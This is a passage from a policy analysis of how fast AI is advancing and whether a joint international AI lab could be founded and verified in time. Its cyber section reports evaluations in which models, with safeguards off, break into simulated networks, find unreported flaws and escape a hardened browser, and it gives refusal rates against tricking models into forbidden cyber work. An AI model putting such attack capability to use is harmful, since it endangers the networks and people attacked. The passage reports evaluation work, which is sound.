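The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's revision found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A seven-month doubling multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, a four-month doubling by 8, and an 89-day doubling by about 17.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer, varies the assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. It reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a plausible systematic error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder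 tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that has not been tested.

The other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), gives a reason to distrust the fastest growth figures. It finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o had a horizon of roughly 6 minutes in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Some of the faster growth since 2024 probably comes from models crossing this easy range. That cannot explain the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because models had by then reached the range where longer tasks are harder.

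*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new tests that METR published in November 2026 as evidence about AI's usefulness in AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it fits the trend.

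METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer passes a check. This works best in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

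### Epoch's capability index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that the frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

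An index point has no obvious meaning, but the technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This rate matches METR's recent trend, which is reassuring, but the rule and the trend are hardly independent, since the rule was derived from models that METR had tested.

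Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* identifies three metrics on which progress has sped up. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where results can be checked, and the paper cautions that other kinds of work may not have seen the same speedup.

### Whether earlier technologies were slower

Nuclear technology also advanced quickly, so the common claim that AI advances faster needs some care. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons in August 1945, and the first full hydrogen-bomb test, in November 1952, yielded about 10 megatons. Yields grew almost 700-fold in just over seven years, doubling roughly every nine months. In biomedical research, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell at a similar pace, from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 some fifteen years later, halving about every eleven months.

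These units are not comparable with task lengths, so the figures cannot show which technology advanced faster. They do show that rapid exponential growth in a headline measure is not unique to AI. Bomb yields stopped growing after the early 1960s because armed forces had little use for anything larger. Few people expect demand for more capable AI to level off in the same way. The more important difference is that AI models already do some of the work of building their successors, which no bomb could do.

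### How long institutions take

| Institution | First proposal | Founding agreement | Working facility | Time from proposal to facility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN | 1949 | Signed 1953, in force 1954 | First accelerator, 1957 | About 8 years |
| Intelsat | 1960 | Interim 1964, definitive 1973 | First satellite, 1965 | Under 5 years |
| International Space Station | 1984 | 1988, replaced in 1998 | First resident crew, 2000 | About 17 years |
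| ITER | 1985 | Signed 2006, in force 2007 | Research planned from 2034 | About 49 years |

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the collaboration to Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in November 1985, and its members now include the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. These rivals share the research and its costs, which is an encouraging precedent for advocates of a joint lab. But the project is also a warning, because the United States left in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, and the members then argued until 2005 over whether to build in France or Japan.

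Construction accounts for much of these times. A fusion reactor or a space station needs parts that nobody has made before, while companies build AI data centres within a year or two. The time needed to reach agreement is a fairer comparison, and that still ranges from about four years to more than twenty. Intelsat's figure depends on the starting point. Forethought traces the first call for a government-created system to a staff report in autumn 1960. Formal international talks began only after the US Congress acted in August 1962, and they took about two years.

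### Five years of doublings

Suppose founding a joint lab takes five years, about as long as CERN's founders needed to bring their treaty into force. The number of doublings in that time is 60 divided by the doubling time in months, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2 raised to that number.

| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Growth in the time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 8.6 | About 380 times |
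| 4 months | 15 | About 33,000 times |
| 89 days | 20.5 | About 1.5 million times |

At the seven-month rate, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours would grow to tasks that take a person about a year of full-time work. At the four-month rate, it would grow to tasks that take nearly ninety working years, longer than anyone's career. No one could time a human doing a task that long, so the last two rows do not describe anything METR could measure.

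The exercise is better treated as an illustration than a forecast, partly because the choice between two defensible doubling times changes the answer by a factor of almost ninety. The calculation also assumes a constant rate for five years, although the fast rate has lasted for only two or three. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the recent speed to the growth of reinforcement learning from a small share of compute spending, and predicts that the pace will fall in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large. Finally, a horizon 380 times longer does not make a model 380 times as useful or dangerous.

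Naam thinks even the starting point is wrong. He compares benchmark horizons with data on how staff at AI companies use models at work, and estimates that models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

A correction by a factor of 33 amounts to about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, the real work would trail the benchmark by about twenty months. A lab that took five years to found would still arrive very late. Naam's more serious claim is that the 80 per cent horizon in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmarks suggested it would. If that continues, the lag will grow from twenty months to many years.

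The company's other figures suggest faster growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March its agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, succeeded on 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they succeeded on 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. At that modest level of reliability, the length of task they can complete seems to have more than doubled in seven months. Staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, so both estimates are uncertain. But either rate would produce substantial change within five years, which is enough to create a mismatch with the time it takes to found an institution.

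### AI that does AI research

Many forecasts of still faster progress depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. Such a loop might cause a rapid rise in capability, known as an intelligence explosion. The published evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most information to disclose.

OpenAI's figures show that its agents help researchers a lot but still have little independence. Besides the gain on longer tasks, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. In a survey, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount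 to keep the agents for three months. Yet iXBT reports that researchers told the company the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people.

The strongest evidence of acceleration concerns Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks there with access to internal data and published their findings on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They measured a speedup of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

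Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the public debate needs far more concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR gave little weight to the most dramatic numbers, which came from informal polls where Anthropic staff guessed that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Even if staff write code 12 times faster, their research may not speed up as much, because they may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

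There are also reasons to doubt that the doubling is general or will last. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with the frontier, which is easier than advancing it. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't settle how much AI contributed. METR itself acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison.

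At OpenAI, agent work per researcher rose elevenfold, but the company's rate of progress, 16.4 index points a year, is only 17 per cent above Epoch's figure of 14. The two figures cover different periods and slightly different indices, and the benefits of agents may take months to show up in a finished model. Still, if such heavy use of AI reliably doubled the pace of progress, we would expect a larger gap. The evidence supports acceleration at one company over one year, but does not yet establish a sustained feedback loop across the industry.

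### What forecasters make of it

Forecasters who accept much the same data disagree widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of catastrophe or the overthrow of a government within six months. According to Mother Jones, most people who worry about such risks think they are more likely to be a few years away. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

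These dates are for automated AI research, not AGI. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to AGI. Forethought's definition of AGI is demanding because it requires AI to match the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Models that cannot yet design one useful evaluation are some way from meeting it, although METR's measurements do not show how many years away they are.

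The dispute is mainly about whether AI's skill at tasks whose results can be checked will carry over to judgement, such as choosing a research direction, and whether something else will hold research back. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months, but changed its mind several times during the study. Sceptics expect the messy parts of research to become the bottleneck.

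Recent forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions, so a government would be unwise to plan an institution around any single date. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that AI would reach a 24-hour task horizon by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and she called her forecasts much too conservative. Naam, however, calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

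### Speed as a reason for a single lab

Brundage argues that a project with a long lead could slow down for safety. Fast progress seems to strengthen this argument, but only indirectly, because a six-month pause uses up a six-month lead whether models improve quickly or slowly. Faster progress means that a developer who loses the lead falls further behind. If task length doubles every seven months, a developer that waits six months falls behind by a factor of 1.8, and if it doubles every four months, by a factor of 2.8. Companies therefore have more reason to skip the pause when progress is fast, which is also when models change most between safety checks.

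The pressure not to pause grows when a developer's own models do much of its research, because pausing their use also delays the next model. A single lab would not fall behind competitors by pausing, and it could use the same models for safety research. This is a good argument for having fewer competitors at the frontier, but merging American companies under government control would also reduce their number, without a treaty. The argument favours an international lab only if the competitor that prevents a pause is in another country and would join.

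### Speed as a reason against founding one

The opposing argument is that the lab would come too late. During five years of negotiation, company models would go through at least eight doublings on the long-run trend, and the lab would then have to catch up while they kept improving. Automated research makes catching up harder, because companies use their unreleased models internally. A lab that relied on public models would be doing its research with weaker tools than the companies it was trying to overtake.

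Delay also affects whether states sign. A country that expects its companies to build decisive AI within three years has little reason to share control of a lab that opens in five. Its rivals can reason the same way and invest in their own projects while negotiations continue, as the Soviet Union did with its atomic bomb during talks on the Baruch Plan.

Inspection treaties face the same problem, however. The UN General Assembly called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The need for speed is therefore a reason to prefer measures that governments can take under their own laws, but no reason to prefer an international inspectorate to a joint lab. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act only a year after Hiroshima. National rules cannot bind foreign developers, but they can be in place before the next few generations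 of models are.

### Two ways to save time

A founding agreement does not have to settle everything. Intelsat's members started with interim terms and a promise to renegotiate. Talks on the definitive agreement began in 1969 and took two years to produce a text, which came into force in February 1973. If the founders had waited for that agreement, the satellites would have had no international owner until eight years after the first launch.

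For AI, the same approach would mean starting with a few allies and an existing company or government laboratory, and leaving voting shares and wider membership for later. This could shorten the delay substantially, but two years of talks, as Intelsat needed, would still span three to six doublings. Partners would also find the promise to renegotiate harder to trust. Intelsat's European members had to wait years for better terms, but American satellites did not become thousands of times more capable in that time. A state that gained a decisive advantage during an AI lab's interim period might see no reason to give up its majority, and prospective partners would know this when they signed.

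Governments could also draft a design before they need it. In early 1946 Lilienthal's board wrote its plan for an international atomic authority in about two months. Governments could prepare a similar plan for AI and keep it until an accident or a sudden jump in capability made leaders willing to act. This would save the months spent on charters, budgets and security rules. But the atomic plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union would not accept each other's terms, and a plan drafted in advance would not resolve such a disagreement unless the crisis changed what governments wanted.

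In a stronger version, states would sign early and agree to found the lab when AI progress passes a set threshold. It is hard to find a threshold that everyone can observe. METR's original tasks became unreliable above 16 hours, and METR's best evidence of acceleration at Anthropic is not public. OpenAI says that companies should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The treaty would need such reports from every leading developer, including those in China, and some way for the other signatories to check them.

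## Military and civilian uses of the same system

One state would struggle to check another's AI progress, partly because a data centre that trains models for hospitals looks much like one that trains models for an army. AI, reactors, rockets and research on viruses are all dual use, meaning that they have both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, states that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian value. Dual use alone therefore does not show that AI needs a different kind of institution.

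### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe classify dual-use technologies by two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use. It is low when the civilian and military versions look alike, when states develop and deploy them in the same way, and when a state can quickly convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It is highest for general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing.

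When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, cheating is hard to detect, so inspectors have to look closely. When the technology is also built into many other military and commercial systems, close inspection is risky for the state being inspected, because inspectors counting one kind of weapon also learn about those other systems. States can usually cope with one of these problems at a time. Battleships were easy to tell from merchant ships, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. When a technology has both problems, neither side will allow the inspections that both need. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone".

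They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and the only agreement among them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. That is a small sample, and the people who proposed the theory also scored the cases. The pattern still deserves some weight because they tried to cover every modern weapons technology rather than pick convenient examples.

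| Technology | Civilian and military use | Integration | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium enrichment | Hard to tell apart | Low | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections |
| Long-range rockets before 1970 | Hard to tell apart | Low | Talks on a freeze failed |
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Easy to tell apart | Low | Treaties limiting missiles |
| Satellites and spacecraft since 1970 | Hard to tell apart | High | Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |
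| Pathogen research since 1953 | Hard to tell apart | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | Ban without verification |
| Frontier AI | Hard to tell apart | High and rising | No arms control treaty |

### Uranium, rockets, viruses and models

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can make both, and enriching uranium to 4 per cent for a power station takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but they could not determine from a model's weights whether its owner intends to use it for customer service or for planning a war.

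Nuclear technology has few uses outside power stations and weapons, so states lose little by letting inspectors in. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how from West German industry. Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that the officials feared for any other military secrets. The officials also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

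Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time, as happened with rockets. In 1962, American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964 and wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, but the Soviet Union refused. Over the next few years, both countries moved their missiles into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept launching from well-known pads. By the 1970s, missiles and space rockets were easy to tell apart, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections.

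A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and during the first talks Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. Yet the United States and Russia later built a space station together, using technology with the same overlap between military and civilian uses. This gives some support to the case for a joint AI lab, because it shows that military rivals can work together on such technology. But the station did not lead to a ban on anti-satellite weapons, so it is not a precedent for ending a military rivalry.

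Reverse genetics, which builds a virus from its known genetic sequence, helps researchers develop vaccines but could also help an attacker recreate a dangerous virus. Many civilian industries now use biotechnology, so inspectors would see a lot of commercially valuable work.

The same frontier AI system can have both civilian and military uses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal tests of one model, Astra, found significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. The two skills overlap because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both begin with finding it. Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *The GPT Dilemma*, points out that a company can adapt a customer-support model for intelligence analysis, and that software that plans deliveries can also plan military supplies.

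Hickey adds that military and civilian uses are easier to tell apart at some stages of a model's life than at others. Data and algorithms indicate little about a model's purpose, and he thinks compute is the most promising input to monitor. Military use may become easier to recognise once an army connects a model to its own weapons and tests the result. A state could therefore agree to limit particular AI weapons even if it could not classify the underlying model as military or civilian.

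Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". This prediction extends their theory beyond the 24 technologies they tested, which don't include AI because they left out technologies that only support or improve weapons. The prediction also concerns agreements that would ban military AI and allow civilian AI. A limit on all training above some amount of compute would not require anyone to distinguish military from civilian AI, but it would also restrict valuable civilian work.

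### What models can do in a cyberattack

The best current evidence that general-purpose models can be dangerous comes from simulated computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small and weakly defended networks.

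AISI then made the tests harder.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
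| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the December results from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the count of 12 from Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

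Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. Its builders put automated protection on each machine, encrypted or signed internal traffic and, unlike in The Last Ones, did not plant a way in. The models started on a machine with network access but no passwords, and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research division. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The institute spent five months building the test and, according to Engadget, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

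This does not prove that AI can break into any company. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and no human security team was watching the network. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. That is probably the most serious weakness, because the models could skip part of the attack that the designers had meant to be hard. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*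 (2026).

OpenAI had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) designated it the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

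Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of attacking known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. During that test, the model found and used two unreported flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. These are OpenAI's findings about its own product, but the designation also obliged the company to delay and restrict that product, and AISI's result gives the findings some independent support.

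OpenAI's release plan also shows how hard it is to tell defence from attack. In its tests of attempts to trick a model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 per cent. OpenAI can monitor requests as users make them, yet its safeguards still let some forbidden work through, and it expects them to block some legitimate defensive work. A foreign government trying to judge the purpose of a rival's model would have much less information.

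### What models can do for novices in a laboratory

The evidence from biology is weaker, at least for beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus by reverse genetics, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biological safeguards turned off.

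The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

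With only nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out an important effect. The confidence interval for the main outcome runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of 2.6 times. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into virologists, but poor evidence about the models of late 2026. It also did not test trained biologists, who might get more from a model because they already have the manual skills.

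Cyberattacks do not depend on manual skill, which may partly explain why the two sets of results look so different. Neither set gives much support for a joint lab. The immediate danger is that criminals or small groups will misuse a model, and a joint lab's model would need the same limits on access as a company's. Governments can require those limits by law and test whether they work.

A joint lab would be more useful if AI changes the balance of power between states. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, examines whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive abilities. The best-known argument for a joint US-Chinese lab starts from the fear that one country will gain an unassailable military advantage.

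### Goldstein and Salib's case for a US–China lab

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, think that a race for such an advantage is too dangerous, because the loser might face annihilation and a country that saw itself falling behind would have a reason to attack before its rival won. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they compare it to a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. Someone who starts half a mile from the finish might sensibly run if the rival starts ten miles away, but two people who start at the same line would do better to cancel the race.

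Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask how the United States and China could cancel it. The main argument, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, has three premises.

1. Giving up advanced AI would cost far more than giving up warheads.
2. A model is non-rivalrous, meaning that one country can use it without leaving less for another, so sharing it costs almost nothing.
3. A bare promise to share is not credible, because a country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one.

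They conclude that both governments should back a single lab and make it the best in the world. Each would then know it had access to the most advanced AI without having to trust the other to hand anything over.

It is largely true that a ban on frontier AI would sacrifice more than arms control does. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, and it may even reuse material from the weapons. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel for American power stations. By contrast, a ban on frontier AI would give up medical, scientific and economic gains along with the military ones. But a ban only on training more capable models would leave existing models in use, so the only loss would be the value of further progress. That value may still be enormous, but it is less than the value of all AI, and a government that feared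 losing control of the next generation of models might accept the loss.

The claim about sharing is true of the model files, but less true of the advantage states want from them. Copying a model leaves the original intact but destroys the owner's lead, which only one side can have. This suits Goldstein and Salib, who want to remove the lead, but it means the leading country gives up a great deal by sharing. Running the model also requires chips, and two countries cannot use the same chip at the same moment.

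The third premise explains why the proposal is for a lab and not a treaty on sharing. A treaty would have a problem familiar from arms control, because a state can show that it has handed over a good model but can hardly prove that it has no better one.

### The lab they propose

The lab would merge two of the most successful American and Chinese developers. Goldstein and Salib use the example of OpenAI and DeepSeek merging into "OpenSeek". The lab would offer the best pay, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it, so it would soon have more compute than anyone else. Staff from the two countries would exchange ideas freely. In their earlier article, Goldstein and Salib suggest having an American and a Chinese chief executive and giving the two governments equal control and equal shares of the profits through tax.

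The lab would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one suited to the politics and values of the United States and one to those of China. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power used to run models, roughly equally. Otherwise, equal access to the model would mean little, because a country with ten times the chips could run ten times as many copies as the other.

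Splitting the compute is the most demanding part of the plan. Most AI chips belong to companies, so the lab could not divide them itself. The two governments would have to limit or redistribute computing power across their economies and convince each other that they had. The United States has instead tried to restrict China's access to advanced chips. A lab meant as an alternative to arms control would therefore depend on a similar agreement, covering the hardware behind most of the AI economy.

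The plan does have an unstated strength. In the dead zone, inspections fail partly because they reveal secrets. If the two countries already share the lab's model, code and training methods, inspecting these would reveal nothing new to either side. Goldstein and Salib make a related point about staff, calling leaks between the two countries "a feature". Companies outside the lab and military systems that use its model would still have secrets, but sharing could leave the two countries with less to hide.

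### Whether one side could keep something better

Goldstein and Salib expect that a secret rival to the lab would need an industrial effort too large to hide. They add that the two governments would need to know only that neither country had a model better than the lab's, not about every model. The section on verification covers how well one state could detect a secret rival.

This works best against a rival that has to start from nothing. A member of the joint lab would already have its latest model and could secretly train it further, paying only for the improvement. Models are easy to copy, which makes the joint lab attractive but also lowers the cost of cheating on it. Because each country is supposed to adjust its own version, a member would also have a legitimate reason to run further training. An inspector would have to distinguish permitted changes, such as teaching the model local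 law, from forbidden ones that made it more capable, even though both could use the same chips and much of the same code.

Whether a government would try depends on what it expected to gain. Suppose a secret project costs *C* and has a probability *p* of producing an advantage worth *A*. Leaving aside the penalty for discovery, the project is worthwhile if

p × A > C.

Goldstein and Salib's case for the lab assumes that *A* could be as large as permanent military dominance. Even a small chance of a prize that large could justify a very expensive project. A country might also start one purely because it suspected the other had. The high stakes that make the lab seem necessary would therefore constantly strain it.

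Their reply would probably draw on the earlier article's argument that small leads are worth little. In their illustration, an AI 5 per cent better than a rival's might bring 5 per cent more of world output, while one 10 per cent better might bring 20 per cent. A country near parity would then gain little from its first investments in a secret project, and its rival could match them. This argument is reasonable if leads grow slowly, but if AI can do much of the work of AI research, a small lead could soon become a large one, and the country that moved first would have less reason to fear a rival catching up.

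An article in Fortune (2026) describes competition over AI as a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Cooperation is stable once everyone expects it, because a share of the stag is worth more than a rabbit. The comparison fits the joint lab only if a country that works alone loses the benefits of cooperation. If a member could use the lab's model while secretly building a better one, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is the better choice whatever the other side does. Good detection and a credible threat of expulsion would move the situation back towards a stag hunt.

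### Whether equal access would end the race

Even if both countries kept their word, they could still compete in putting a model to military and economic use. One might connect it to better drones, or adopt it faster in its factories. Hickey notes that states gain from a general-purpose technology when their economies and armed forces can absorb it. He gives the example of electricity, which made warships faster, improved their communications and helped them avoid detection.

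This kind of competition would be safer in one respect, because neither country would have to cut corners on training the model. It would also be more familiar, since the United States and China already compete in drones, ships and trade. A lab that ended the race to build models without ending this competition would be a real achievement, but it would fall short of the stable balance of power that Goldstein and Salib describe. A country that was losing the competition in weapons might again try to catch up by developing a model in secret.

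### Whether a state would share its main economic asset

Unlike CERN's physics results, a frontier model could become one of the most valuable products in the world, and a joint US–China lab would give the owner's main competitor half the control and profits. Intelsat, a commercial satellite system, is a closer precedent, but the United States initially kept a majority of the votes, shared the system mainly with friendly countries, and did not share its rockets. Chips are the only equivalent of the rockets that a government could keep after giving away a frontier model, and the joint lab would divide those too.

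Current American policy conflicts with a joint lab that includes China. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes the administration's goal as spreading American models on American hardware around the world, partly to keep control over increasingly powerful AI. Sharing the best model with China would undermine both American sales and that control.

The footrace also suggests that the leader will agree only when its lead is small. In March 2025 Goldstein and Salib themselves judged that China's best public model was a generation behind America's. If the gap is wide, the leader has reason to keep racing. If it is narrow but uncertain, each side can persuade itself that it is winning. The argument is strongest when both governments know that they are close and believe that losing would be a disaster. Those conditions are narrow but could arise, perhaps after a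 Chinese company indisputably matched the best American model.

### Whether AI is something a state either has or lacks

The argument assumes that coming second could be fatal. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, disputes this. It argues that having any nuclear weapons at all matters most, because even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position. It describes the value of AI as continuous, like that of aircraft carriers or electricity. On this view, a somewhat better model brings a somewhat greater advantage, and a country with the second-best model still has most of the benefits.

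If a slightly better secret model brings only a slight advantage, the United States and China have less to fear from a race. That weakens the case for a joint lab, but it would also make the lab easier to sustain, since members would gain little by cheating. If some future system instead gives its owner a lasting and decisive lead, the lab would be most valuable but also least stable, because each member would be most tempted to cheat.

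AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might have this binary effect but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. The December cyber tests suggest a possibility in between. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed. A steady improvement in capability may have produced this abrupt change in results. If similar jumps occurred in finding submarines or disabling a rival's communications, a modest lead could matter a great deal for a while. However, a test on one simulated network with no human defenders cannot show that they will. A country that lost ground in this way could also recover if its own next model crossed the same threshold a few months later.

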